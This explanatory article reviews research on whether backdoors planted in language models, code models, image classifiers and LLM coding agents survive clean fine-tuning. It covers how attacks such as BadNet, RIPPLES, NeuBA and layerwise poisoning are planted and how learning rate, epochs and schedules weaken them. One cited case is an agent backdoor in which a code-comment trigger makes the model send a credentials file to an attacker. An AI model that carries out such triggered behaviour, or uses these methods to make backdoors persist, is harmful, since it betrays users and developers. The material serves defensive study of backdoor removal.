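# How learning rate, epochs and dataset size affect whether backdoors survive fine-tuning

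## What is measured when a backdoored model is trained further?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) describes a backdoored sentiment classifier, a model that labels film reviews positive or negative. It works normally unless the text contains the meaningless string "cf". When a test sentence complains of a "lifeless movie", the model gives a 0.10% probability that the review is positive. Inserting "cf" before "lifeless" raises that probability to 100%, although the meaning is unchanged for a human reader.

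Two parties train a backdoored model, first an attacker and then an unsuspecting user. The attacker takes an ordinary pretrained model, trains it on a mixture of normal examples and examples that carry both the trigger and the label the attacker wants, and publishes the resulting weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The share of the attacker's training data that carries the trigger is the poisoning rate; Kurita and colleagues used 50%. Training a large model from scratch costs too much for most developers, so the user downloads the published weights and continues training on their own clean data, a step called fine-tuning. Here fine-tuning means that all the weights change, unless stated otherwise. The backdoor reaches the finished product only if it survives this training, and the attacker neither chose nor knew the learning rate and optimizer the user would use.

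### Attack success, clean accuracy and the baseline

The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. But if the attacker wants "positive" and half of the test reviews are positive anyway, a classifier with no backdoor would score about 50%. Kurita and colleagues therefore insert the trigger only into reviews whose true label is negative, and report the share that the model calls positive as the label flip rate (LFR). *BITE* (2022), a paper on another text backdoor, calls the same quantity the attack success rate, so anyone comparing two papers has to check which inputs each rate covers.

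A high LFR alone does not show that a model has a backdoor. In one run by Kurita and colleagues, the attacker's training went wrong and the model ended with an LFR of 100% but a clean accuracy (accuracy on inputs without a trigger) of 50.9%, which is chance level on a task with two labels. A model that called every review positive, with or without "cf", would get the same figures. A model counts as backdoored only if its LFR and clean accuracy are both high. The user also needs to check both, because fine-tuning that removes the backdoor but ruins the classifier achieves little.

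The LFR also has to be compared with that of a model that nobody poisoned, because such a model makes ordinary mistakes, and a nonsense word in the middle of a sentence can cause a few more. In experiments by Kurita and colleagues, a never-poisoned version of BERT, a widely used text model from 2018, had an LFR of 4.2% on one task. On another task, spotting offensive posts, its LFR was 7.3% with the default settings and 13.9% with a higher learning rate and a smaller batch. The baseline therefore changes with the settings under study, so a fair comparison needs a clean model fine-tuned in exactly the same way as the poisoned one.

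In one run with XLNet, another text model, the poisoned classifier still had an LFR of 13.6% after aggressive fine-tuning, but the never-poisoned XLNet, fine-tuned with the same settings, had an LFR of 12.9%. The backdoor could therefore explain almost none of the remaining LFR. Without this comparison, the 13.6% would suggest that the backdoor still worked on roughly one triggered review in seven.

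With subtler triggers, the baseline can account for most of the ASR. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, tested triggered film reviews on a BERT classifier trained only on clean data. The classifier gave the attacker's label to 8.92% of the reviews when the trigger was an inserted word, 25.46% when it was a particular sentence structure, and between about 79% and 85% when it was a style of writing, such as that of the Bible or of poetry. Rewriting a review in biblical style can change its meaning, so that the attacker's label becomes the correct one, and it can also produce text unlike anything in the training data. Shen and colleagues propose reporting the absolute value of the difference between the poisoned and the clean model's ASR, which reduces the result for the biblical style from 94.7% to 14.7 percentage points.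 In studies of removal it is better to keep the sign, because a fine-tuned model's ASR can fall slightly below its baseline, and an absolute value would count that as a surviving backdoor.

Researchers often plot a backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) against the amount or intensity of clean training. This survival curve typically starts near 100%, and the backdoor is completely removed when the curve falls to the clean baseline, which may be well above zero.

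### What one update does

Training proceeds in small corrections. The program runs some examples through the model and condenses the errors into a single number, the loss. It then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew. One update changes all the weights at once:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

If the gradient for some weight is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.005; doubling the learning rate doubles the step. During clean fine-tuning, the gradient comes only from examples without the trigger, so any change to the backdoor is a side effect of reducing the loss on the user's task.

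Each update averages the gradients from a batch of examples. A small batch gives a noisier estimate of the gradient over the whole fine-tuning dataset. An epoch is one pass over that dataset.

The formula above is plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Practitioners often add momentum, which carries part of each step over into the following ones. Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, show that a momentum of 0.9 eventually multiplies each gradient's total contribution by ten, so the effective learning rate is higher than the stated one.

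Adam, the optimizer that Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014), sets the step for each weight separately by dividing a running average of its gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. If all gradients become ten times larger, the factor of ten cancels and the step stays the same, whereas under SGD it would grow tenfold. Adam's learning rate is therefore a rough upper limit on how far any weight moves in one update, and it is not comparable to an SGD learning rate. For example, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, trained the same language model with learning rates of 0.25 to 1 for SGD and 0.001 to 0.004 for Adam.

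Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly towards zero at each update. In AdamW, the version of Adam now common for language models, each weight shrinks by the learning rate times a decay factor times the weight itself (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). Raising the learning rate therefore also strengthens the decay, even if the decay factor stays the same. Older implementations instead add a penalty on large weights to the loss. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017), which introduced AdamW, points out that the two methods are equivalent with plain SGD but not with Adam.

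### How many updates a fine-tuning run contains

Much of the research on text backdoors uses SST-2, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has about 67,000 training sentences from film reviews that people have labelled by sentiment. *BERT* (2018) used a batch size of 32, three epochs and a learning rate between 0.00002 and 0.00005, and many later papers copied these settings. On SST-2, they give about 2,094 updates per epoch, or about 6,300 in total. A batch size of 8 would give four times as many updates over three epochs.

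| Training sentences | Batch size | Epochs | Updates | Sentences processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67,000 | 32 | 3 | about 6,300 | 201,000 |
| 67,000 | 8 | 3 | about 25,100 | 201,000 |
| 67,000 | 32 | 12 | about 25,100 | 804,000 |
| 6,700 | 32 | 3 | about 630 | 20,100 |
| 6,700 | 32 | 30 | about 6,300 | 201,000 |

Epochs, dataset size and batch size all change the number of updates, so an experiment that varies one of them often varies the number of updates too. Suppose a user cuts the dataset to a tenth, keeps three epochs and finds that more of the backdoor survives. The cause may be that the model saw fewer different sentences, or that it went through 630 updates instead of 6,300. In the second case, 30 epochs on the small dataset might have removed as much of the backdoor as three on the full one. Likewise, if a batch size of 8 removes more of a backdoor than a batch size of 32, the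 reason may be the noise of small batches or the fourfold number of updates. Separating these explanations requires a comparison that fixes the number of updates and lets the number of epochs vary.

This problem came up earlier in research on ordinary training. Shallue and colleagues reviewed a long dispute over whether large batches produce worse models, and found that much of the disagreement came from how the studies had set their training budgets and tuned their learning rates. Some had fixed the number of updates, while others had fixed the number of epochs, which gives large batches fewer updates. For this reason, Srećković and colleagues compared SGD and Adam both ways. When every run processed the same amount of text, a batch size of 1,024 allowed only a sixteenth as many updates as a batch size of 64, and SGD did poorly with large batches. With more updates it caught up a good deal,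 because much of its apparent failure had been slow progress.

The cumulative learning rate, the sum of the learning rates of all updates, is a rough way to compare different runs. For 6,300 updates at a constant 0.00002, it is about 0.13. If the rate falls steadily to zero over the run, as it does in many text experiments, the sum is half that. Raising the rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 multiplies the sum by 2.5, and cutting the batch size from 32 to 8 multiplies it by another four because there are four times as many updates, so the two changes together increase it tenfold. The measure ignores the size and direction of the gradients, and its values for Adam can't be compared with those for SGD. It also treats many small steps as equal to a few large ones, which may be wrong for backdoors.

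### Three settings for clean training

The experiments also differ in the purpose of the clean training. One common purpose is to adapt a general model to a user's new task, usually by replacing the last layer, which produces the labels, and then training the whole network. Sha, He and colleagues (2022) study this with image models in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*. Since the user has to fine-tune anyway, any removal of the backdoor requires no extra work. The attacker may also lose control of the target label, because replacing the last layer removes the old labels. In one version of the setup, the attacker can only hope that all triggered images will end up in the same class, without knowing which.

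The text experiments of Kurita and colleagues belong to this setting because sentiment analysis is a new task for a general model such as BERT, but the attacker had already trained the poisoned copy on that task. In some runs the attacker used the same dataset that the user would later choose, and in others reviews from IMDb, Yelp or Amazon. The experiments therefore also vary how well the attacker guesses the user's data.

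When a user fine-tunes a classifier on clean data from its own task, the classifier already works and could be used as it is. The further training serves only to remove a suspected backdoor, so all the computing time it takes and any accuracy it loses count against it. The natural baseline is the classifier's accuracy before this training. Sha and colleagues call this the standalone scenario and give the defender a clean version of the model's original training data, though defenders in practice may have much less data.

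Post-training of a language model is the setting closest to current commercial practice. A developer takes a large language model and trains it further to follow instructions or to act as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues note in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) that Cursor trained its coding model Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, another developer's model. Post-training commonly includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate recorded examples, and then reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and is updated based on a score for the result.

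The experiments of Zhan and colleagues have no label to flip, so they need different measurements. The trigger is a comment in program code, and the attack succeeds if the model issues a command that sends a file of credentials to the attacker's server. A never-poisoned model would hardly ever produce that exact command, so the clean baseline should be close to zero. A backdoor that fires without its trigger is a more pressing worry, so Zhan and colleagues also report a false triggering rate, the share of clean inputs on which the model issues the command. They measure ordinary usefulness by the share of programming tasks that the model completes.

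The supervised stage lasts 3,000 updates with a batch size of 8 on 5,000 recorded task attempts, or a little under five epochs. Each attempt is a long exchange of messages and commands, so one update on eight of them involves far more text than one update on 32 sentences from film reviews. Update counts are therefore a sound basis for comparing runs within an experiment, but a much weaker one for comparing a sentiment classifier with a coding agent.

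## How does the learning rate affect backdoors in text classifiers?

A modest increase in the learning rate can weaken a backdoor that survives other changes to fine-tuning. Kurita and colleagues poisoned BERT and then fine-tuned it on clean SST-2 reviews for three epochs, using Adam, a batch size of 32 and a learning rate that started at 0.00002 and fell linearly to zero. Their most resilient backdoor survived with a label flip rate (LFR) of 100% and a clean accuracy of 92.3%. When they raised only the starting learning rate, to 0.00005, the LFR fell to 65.0% and the clean accuracy to 90.1%. Adding weight decay, cutting the batch size to 8 or replacing Adam with SGD left the LFR at 99.7% or higher.

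The total amount of training does not explain the difference. A batch size of 8 raised the cumulative learning rate from about 0.06 to 0.25 but barely weakened the backdoor. The higher learning rate raised it only to about 0.16, yet cut the LFR by a third. So about 6,300 larger steps weakened the backdoor more than about 25,000 smaller ones. Kurita and colleagues give one figure per setting, without a spread across repeated runs, but a gap of 35 points is unlikely to be noise.

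A formula in the same paper suggests why large steps might be worse for a backdoor. The attacker's loss is low when the backdoor works, and η stands for the learning rate. After one step of plain gradient descent on the user's task:

change in attacker's loss = −η × (attacker's gradient · user's gradient) + terms of order η²

The dot is the inner product, which is negative when the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions. A step that helps the user's task then raises the attacker's loss and weakens the backdoor. Raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 multiplies the first term by 2.5 and the η² terms by 6.25. If the user covers the same distance in many small steps, the first terms add up to roughly the same total, while the η² terms shrink. The extra loss at high rates may therefore come from the η² terms. Kurita and colleagues did not measure these terms, and Adam does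 not follow the raw gradient, so this is only a possible explanation.

### Three attacks at the higher rate

Kurita and colleagues next combined the rate of 0.00005 with a batch size of 8 and compared three ways of planting the backdoor. BadNet trains the model on poisoned examples. RIPPLe adds a penalty whenever the inner product above is negative, so that clean training should disturb the backdoor less. RIPPLES, the attack used in the earlier tests, also changes each trigger word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. Before poisoning the model, the attacker replaces this embedding with the average embedding of ten words typical of the target label, such as "great" and "amazing".

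The table gives the LFR in percent, first at the default settings and then at the higher rate with the smaller batch.

| Task and attacker's data | BadNet | RIPPLe | RIPPLES | Never poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, user's own data | 100 → 39.5 | 100 → 50.5 | 100 → 63.1 | 4.2 → 6.3 |
| Sentiment, IMDb | 14.5 → 10.3 | 99.8 → 29.6 | 100 → 52.8 | 4.2 → 6.3 |
| Sentiment, Yelp | 100 → 25.5 | 100 → 14.3 | 100 → 50.0 | 4.2 → 6.3 |
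| Sentiment, Amazon | 100 → 14.7 | 100 → 10.3 | 100 → 55.8 | 4.2 → 6.3 |
| Toxicity, user's own data | 99.2 → 56.7 | 100 → 64.2 | 100 → 100 | 7.3 → 13.9 |
| Toxicity, Jigsaw | 74.2 → 57.1 | 80.4 → 65.0 | 96.7 → 81.7 | 7.3 → 13.9 |
| Toxicity, Twitter | 79.5 → 49.6 | 87.1 → 66.7 | 100 → 91.3 | 7.3 → 13.9 |

On sentiment classification, BadNet and RIPPLe lost between half and nine tenths of their LFR, excluding BadNet with IMDb data, which had already failed at the default rate. RIPPLES kept at least half of its LFR. With the user's own data, its LFR was 63.1%, slightly below the 65.0% it reached with a batch size of 32, so quadrupling the updates again made little difference.

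The toxicity backdoors survived much better. RIPPLES stayed at 100% when the attacker had the user's data, and the classifier was almost as good as a never-poisoned one, with a macro F1 score (an accuracy measure that gives both labels equal weight) of 78.7 against 79.3. The two tests differ in other ways, though, so this result doesn't show that backdoors in toxicity classifiers are inherently tougher. Kurita and colleagues inserted three trigger words into each toxicity post but only one into each film review. The toxicity dataset is also much smaller. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) lists 12,380 training posts for it, which at a batch size of 8 gives about 4,600 updates over three epochs, compared with about 25,000 on SST-2.

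Kurita and colleagues could not make the comparison on the third task, spam detection, because the loss on clean emails diverged at learning rates above 0.00002.

### The size of the rate or its mismatch with the attacker's

The attacker had poisoned the model at a learning rate of 0.00002 in all these runs, so two explanations fit the results. Large steps may be bad for backdoors in general, or the attacker's training may fit the backdoor to one step size, so that it breaks when the user trains with another. If the second explanation is right, an attacker could avoid the mismatch by guessing the user's learning rate.

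Kurita and colleagues tested this by repeating the RIPPLES poisoning at 0.00005, the same rate as the user's. If the mismatch had been the cause, the LFR should have climbed back towards 100%. With the user's own data it was 60.2%, compared with 63.1% after poisoning at 0.00002. The corresponding rates were 53.1% and 50.0% with Yelp reviews, and 56.7% and 55.8% with Amazon reviews. These rates are based on a few hundred negative reviews, so differences of one to three points mean little. The run with IMDb reviews was the failed one mentioned earlier, in which clean accuracy dropped to chance level. In the other three runs, matching the user's learning rate lowered clean accuracy by two to three points and gave the attacker almost no benefit.

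Kurita and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning at a learning rate close to the point where training diverges can be an effective countermeasure. Their control supports the view that the size of the rate itself matters, but only for one attack and one pair of rates. "Effective" is somewhat too strong, because the strongest attack still flipped at least half of the negative reviews.

### Selective removal or general damage

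Training close to the point of divergence may also harm the classifier, so some of the apparent backdoor removal could be general damage. This concern is greatest for XLNet. A never-poisoned XLNet had a clean accuracy of 93.9% at the default settings but only 85.4% at a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 8, so its error rate more than doubled. Under the same change, the LFR of RIPPLES fell from 99–100% to 28–40%. The LFRs of BadNet and RIPPLe ended within 2.5 points of the never-poisoned model's 12.9%.

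Even so, general damage to the models cannot explain most of the removal. The poisoned XLNet models still labelled between 85% and 91% of clean reviews correctly, while the simpler backdoors had almost disappeared. Among the four RIPPLES runs, the one with the lowest clean accuracy (86.6%) kept the highest LFR (40.2%), and the one with the highest accuracy (90.7%) kept the lowest LFR (28.3%). If damage were the main cause, the runs should show the opposite pattern, although four runs with different poisoning data do not establish a trend.

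The BERT results are stronger evidence that the higher learning rate weakens the backdoor itself. The never-poisoned model lost only two points of accuracy at the higher rate, from 92.9% to 90.9%. The LFR of the RIPPLe backdoor planted with Yelp reviews fell from 100% to 14.3%, while that model's clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.3%. Such a small loss of accuracy on ordinary reviews cannot explain the 86-point drop in LFR.

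The trade-off between removing a backdoor and preserving performance can be much worse in other kinds of model. *When the World Lies* (2026) tested a world model, a network that predicts how an environment responds to actions and that developers use to train a controller. At a learning rate of 0.0001, a controller trained on the poisoned world model scored 952.1 in ordinary conditions and 16.9 when the trigger was present. Raising the rate to 0.001 barely helped. At 0.003 the gap closed, with scores of 647.8 and 669.5, but the score for a never-poisoned world model given the same fine-tuning dropped from 957.1 to 155.7. With less clean data, the trigger made no difference because neither the poisoned nor the never-poisoned model worked any more, and both scored about 50.

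### Curves up to the point where training fails

*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2021) plots the LFR on SST-2 for learning rates up to 0.0001, which gives a clearer picture than two rates can of where the decline begins and how steep it is. At 0.00002, BadNet, RIPPLe and the paper's new attack all worked. BadNet and RIPPLe began to weaken at 0.00005, and their LFRs fell below 50% at 0.00007. The plot does not include RIPPLES, because Li and colleagues left out the step that replaces the trigger's embedding.

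Li and colleagues' own attack computes the attacker's loss from the output of every layer, not just the last, so that the lower layers also learn to respond to the trigger. They report that this layerwise backdoor lasted until the learning rate was so high that fine-tuning no longer converged properly, though it weakened. At a rate of 0.0001, its LFR on SST-2 was 56.5%, compared with 18.0% for RIPPLe, 12.0% for BadNet and 8.9% for a never-poisoned model. The layerwise model's clean accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 92.5% for the never-poisoned model.

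On the longer IMDb reviews, at the same learning rate of 0.0001, a layerwise backdoor planted with SST-2 data had an LFR of only 15.0%, not far above the 8.6% of a never-poisoned model. But Li and colleagues had inserted only one trigger into each review, and the reviews average 230 words. With ten triggers per review, the LFR rose to 55.7%, and BadNet's rose from 11.0% to 37.0%. Some of this increase may come from ten nonsense words confusing the classifier, and they do not report the LFR of a never-poisoned model with ten triggers. A backdoor that looks erased in a test with one trigger may still respond to several.

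For spam detection, Li and colleagues used a rate of 0.00005. They had no trouble training on Enron, the email collection on which Kurita and colleagues had seen divergence above 0.00002, and all their classifiers reached an F1 score of at least 98. The highest usable rate evidently depends on more than the model and the dataset. Results for the backdoors also varied widely at this one rate. When the attacker and the user both used Lingspam, a second spam dataset, BadNet had an LFR of 82.1%. When both used Enron, the LFR was 33.6%, and when the attacker used Lingspam and the user Enron, it was 2.0%. The match between the attacker's data and the user's can thus matter more than raising the rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 did in the sentiment tests.

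Zhang and colleagues designed NeuBA, a backdoor attack that does not depend on the user's task. It trains the pretrained model to produce a fixed internal output for each of six triggers. The user's new classification layer then maps that output to a label that depends on the layer's random starting weights. After five epochs at a learning rate of 0.00002, the ASR of the best triggers on BERT was between 91.9% and 100% on SST-2, the toxicity posts and Enron. At higher rates it fell markedly on all three tasks, although Zhang and colleagues warn that large rates may also hurt performance on clean data.

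Zhang and colleagues planted the NeuBA backdoor at a learning rate of 0.00005, and it survived fine-tuning at 0.00002 almost completely. The mismatch did little to weaken the backdoor when the user's rate was the lower one, which again suggests that survival depends on the size of the user's steps.

In VGGNet, an image classifier, the learning rate had less effect on NeuBA. At large rates, VGGNet failed to learn to classify traffic signs, and the ASR was 0%. This result gives no information about the backdoor because the classifier had not learned its task, although it would look like perfect removal on a survival curve. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned VGGNet with SGD, starting from a default rate of 0.001, so its curve cannot be plotted on the same learning-rate axis as BERT's.

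A longer experiment on program code more clearly separates the effect of the learning rate from that of the number of updates. *Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models* (2023) fine-tuned PLBART, a model pretrained on code, for 30,000 updates at each of five learning rates between 0.00002 and 0.001. At 0.0005 and above, the model quickly lost the backdoor. At 0.00002 and 0.00005, the attack success rate (ASR) levelled off near 65%. If the low rates had only removed the backdoor more slowly, the ASR should have kept falling.

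### A watermark that higher rates did not remove

Backdoors also have a legitimate use as watermarks. A developer can plant one in a model and later check whether a product responds to the trigger, to prove that the product contains that model. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2022) did this with BERT in *Watermarking Pre-trained Language Models with Backdooring*, changing only the embeddings of the trigger words. They measured the share of triggered texts that received the owner's label, which amounts to the LFR.

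Earlier work had found that high learning rates weaken backdoors, so Gu and colleagues fine-tuned a watermarked model on SST-2 at rates of 0.000005, 0.00001, 0.00002, 0.0001 and 0.001, each with five batch sizes. The trigger was the phrase "green idea nose elephant joke". The rate had little effect on the watermark up to 0.0001, and at 0.001 the model failed to learn the task. In tests by Li and colleagues, however, a rate of 0.0001 almost completely removed BadNet and RIPPLe from BERT on the same dataset. Whether a backdoor survives a given rate evidently depends on how the attacker planted it.

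Gu and colleagues also made a version of the watermark for a single task. When they fine-tuned the model at the ordinary learning rate of 0.00002 on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the watermark's success rate dropped from nearly 100% to 6.95%. They saw no such drop on SNLI, a dataset of the same kind and similar size. They suspect that the greater variety of texts in MNLI caused the drop, but did not test this. Learning rate alone therefore does not determine whether a backdoor survives.

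The experiments test few learning rates in the usual BERT range of 0.00002 to 0.00005. Kurita and colleagues tested its two ends. In the curve by Li and colleagues, the older backdoors fell below 50% only at 0.00007, above this range. Gu and colleagues tested two rates below the range, as well as 0.00002 and 0.0001, but nothing between those last two, where other backdoors began to fade. A user who keeps to the lower end of the range should expect most of these backdoors to survive. At the upper end, some lose a good part of their effect, but few disappear. The rates that nearly removed BadNet and RIPPLe on SST-2 are higher than most users would choose.

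### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on encoders, the family of text models that includes BERT, has largely kept the learning rate fixed, so it tests the older findings only indirectly. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) poisoned larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa, a closely related model, until the ASR exceeded 95%, then fine-tuned all the weights on clean data. With the rare word "mn" as the trigger, the ASR on SST-2 was still 77.63% in BERT but only 13.75% in RoBERTa. On customer reviews, the ASRs were similar, at 43.17% in BERT and 46.08% in RoBERTa. The SST-2 results show that two similar models can differ by more than 60 points without any deliberate change in the learning rate.

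Luong and Chen also found an ASR of more than 99% in both models on CoLA, a test of whether a sentence is grammatical. But the attacker's label there is "ungrammatical", and a stray "mn" can make a sentence ungrammatical, so a model that was never poisoned might often give the same answer. The main results don't include such a model for comparison.

Two re-runs of NeuBA produced results that differ from the original and from each other. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Patronus*, fine-tuned for three epochs at a learning rate of 0.00002 and measured an ASR of 75.92% on SST-2 and 11.15% on IMDb. *UOR* (2023), which compares NeuBA with a newer attack, reports a lower ASR on SST-2 than on IMDb. NeuBA reached 11.92% on SST-2, little more than the 9.58% of a never-poisoned model, and 30.60% on IMDb, where the never-poisoned model had 6.50%. Scoring may explain part of the disagreement, since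 Zhang and colleagues took the best result for each label across several random starts. The two re-runs differ by 64 points on SST-2, more than the 35-point change that Kurita and colleagues observed when they raised the learning rate.

The most direct recent test of the learning rate comes from outside text classification. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) examines a language model that reasons in internal vectors instead of written words. After 25 epochs of clean fine-tuning at 0.00001 or 0.00003, the ASR was still at least 99% in all six runs. At 0.0001, it was 33% without weight decay, and 69% and 0% with two strengths of decay. Clean accuracy was 99% or 100% in every run, so the higher rate weakened this backdoor without visibly damaging the model. But the three results at 0.0001 do not rise or fall steadily with weight decay, and each comes from a single run tested on 100 inputs. The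 ASR dropped sharply somewhere between 0.00003 and 0.0001, but these results are too few and too varied to predict how much of the backdoor would remain.

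## What does a large learning rate cost in accuracy, and can a schedule reduce the cost?

For several years, the common view in research on image classifiers was that fine-tuning alone does not remove backdoors. Much of the support for this view came from *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), which fine-tuned three backdoored networks on clean data. The triggers were a particular pair of sunglasses for a face recogniser, a noise pattern for a speech recogniser and a sticky note for a traffic-sign detector. *Fine-Pruning* concluded that the user should first prune the network, by deleting neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, and then fine-tune it.

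Their results for fine-tuning alone were more mixed than this conclusion suggests. The ASR fell from 100% to 0% for the face backdoor, from 77% to 43.5% for the speech backdoor, and from 99.1% to 92.1% for the traffic-sign backdoor. Clean accuracy did not fall in any of the three cases.

Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to dormant neurons. If a backdoor sits in neurons that output zero on every clean input, training on clean data produces no gradient for their weights and so doesn't change them. On this account the learning rate should hardly matter, because a zero gradient gives a zero step at any rate. But large steps elsewhere in the network can change a dormant neuron's inputs, which may make it active. Liu and colleagues also describe fine-tuning as using a lower learning rate than the original training, because they expect the final weights to be close to the starting ones.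 A defence that works this way can change the backdoored weights only slightly.

### Raising the rate on a watermark

In *REFIT*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) studied backdoors that serve as watermarks. They suspected that fine-tuning had failed to remove them in earlier work because the learning rates were too low. One earlier study had fine-tuned at 0.001, a hundredth of the rate at which the original training began, and its watermarks had survived.

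Chen and colleagues repeated that study's watermarking on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 50,000 small training photographs, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. They then fine-tuned the models with a learning rate that started at 0.00001 and doubled every 20 epochs. Almost nothing happened around 0.001. The models began to change noticeably at about 0.005, and the watermark's success rate became low only at even higher rates.

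The experiment does not fully isolate the learning rate, because the model had already trained for 180 epochs by the time the rate reached 0.005. But when the rate doubles at each stage, all the earlier stages together contribute slightly less cumulative learning rate than the current stage alone, so accumulated training can explain only a small part of the change.

After each doubling of the learning rate, accuracy on ordinary images dropped and then recovered within 20 epochs, while the watermark's success rate kept falling. Training on clean data can restore accuracy on the model's task, but clean data contain nothing that would restore the watermark. This suggests a schedule that uses a high rate to disrupt both, then a lower rate to recover accuracy.

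It also helps when a user does not know the trigger and so cannot measure the ASR. Chen and colleagues recommend an initial rate high enough to lower accuracy considerably in the first few steps, but not so high that the final model is little better than one trained from scratch.

### Backdoors in the model's own task and in a new one

Sha and colleagues tested higher learning rates against five backdoor attacks on PreAct-ResNet18, a common image classifier. BadNets stamps a visible patch on the image, and Blended faintly overlays a second picture. LF uses a trigger that is hard to notice in the image's frequency spectrum, Inputaware generates a different trigger for each image, and WaNet warps the image slightly. Each attack poisoned 10% of the training data. In the hardest setting, the defender fine-tuned each model on a clean version of its training data.

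Ordinary fine-tuning often failed to remove the backdoor in those experiments. The Blended attack on CIFAR-10 still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.8% after 100 epochs. Fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.1 removed the backdoor within one epoch, but it also lowered clean accuracy.

The paper is inconsistent about the learning rate used in ordinary fine-tuning. It gives the rate as 0.001, the same as in the original training. In its comparison of rates, however, the low rate that leaves the ASR high appears to be 0.0001, while 0.001 gradually removes the backdoor over 100 epochs. The failed Blended run may therefore have used either rate. Both are far below 0.1, so there is still a contrast between low and high rates, but its size is uncertain by a factor of ten.

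Ordinary fine-tuning was much better at removing the backdoor when the user had a new task. Sha and colleagues planted BadNets in a CIFAR-100 classifier, replaced its last layer and fine-tuned the whole network on CIFAR-10. The ASR was 37.8% after one epoch and settled near 20% after 20 epochs. Chance would give about 10% with ten classes, so a trace of the backdoor probably remained.

The backdoor planted by BadEncoder, an attack on image encoders, disappeared faster still. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, and a small classifier predicts the label from those numbers. Sha and colleagues reused a backdoored encoder trained on CIFAR-10 for STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. The ASR was 99.8% when they trained only the classifier. When they also trained the encoder, at a rate of 0.0003, the ASR fell to 12.7% within one epoch. They had trained the encoder with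 Adam, and if they also fine-tuned it with Adam, 0.0003 is not a low rate by the standards of the SGD experiments.

In a second pairing, an encoder trained on STL-10 and used for CIFAR-10, the ASR was 0.2% even with the encoder frozen. That backdoor had never carried over to the new task, so its absence after full fine-tuning does not mean that fine-tuning removed it.

These results explain part of the disagreement about whether fine-tuning removes backdoors. A model that already performs its task well has small gradients on clean data, so its weights barely change at a low learning rate. A new task produces larger errors, and therefore larger weight changes, even at an ordinary rate. Sha and colleagues point out that most of the work reporting that fine-tuning fails had fine-tuned models on their original task.

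### The price of a constant high rate

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, measured the accuracy cost over a long series of fine-tuning rounds. They simulated a deployed model that its owner retrains regularly because the incoming data slowly change. In each round they shifted the colours of CIFAR-10 photographs or rotated MNIST's handwritten digits by a further four degrees, then fine-tuned a small network, ResNet-9, on the altered images for five epochs.

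They measure a backdoor's survivability, which is the number of rounds its ASR stays above a chosen threshold after the poisoning stops. They set the threshold at 50% and followed each backdoor for 14 rounds, so the highest possible score is 14. A score of 0 means that the ASR was at or below 50% after the first clean round. A backdoor can therefore score 0 and still be present, for example with an ASR of 45%.

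Li, Bhagoji and colleagues tested BadNets, Blended and WaNet, each with five separately trained models. When they raised the constant learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5, survivability fell to 0 for all three attacks on both datasets. The table shows the percent clean accuracy after 15 rounds, with the last row for a schedule described below.

| Training in each round | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
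| None | 46 | 74 |
| Constant rate of 0.005 | 99 | 92 |
| Constant rate of 0.5 | 91 | 60 |
| Rate rising to 0.5, then falling to 0 | 99 | 91 |

On CIFAR-10, retraining at a constant rate of 0.5 left the classifier less accurate than the 74% it would have had without any update. On MNIST, the high rate lowered accuracy by eight points, but the retrained model was still far more accurate than one that was never updated, because rotation harms an outdated digit classifier much more than the colour shift harms a photograph classifier.

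A learning rate of 0.5 was also more extreme than it looks, because Li, Bhagoji and colleagues used SGD with a momentum of 0.9, which makes the effective rate about 5. The learning-rate thresholds in these image experiments therefore do not transfer directly from one study to another, even when both used SGD.

### Two schedules that rise and fall

Super-fine-tuning, a schedule from Sha and colleagues, changes the learning rate during the run. For the first ten epochs, the rate repeatedly rises linearly from 0.0003 to 0.1 and falls back to 0.0003. After that, it moves between 0.0003 and a much lower peak of 0.001 until the run ends. The high rates are meant to disrupt the backdoor, and the low rates to restore ordinary accuracy. The second phase is meant to limit overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training images.

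Super-fine-tuning reduced the ASR of the Blended backdoor that had survived 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning from 99.8% to about 8%, roughly what Sha and colleagues would expect from a clean model. Clean accuracy was 93.7%. They report that the schedule sharply reduced the ASR of all five attacks, and that in most cases accuracy did not drop even after the first epoch.

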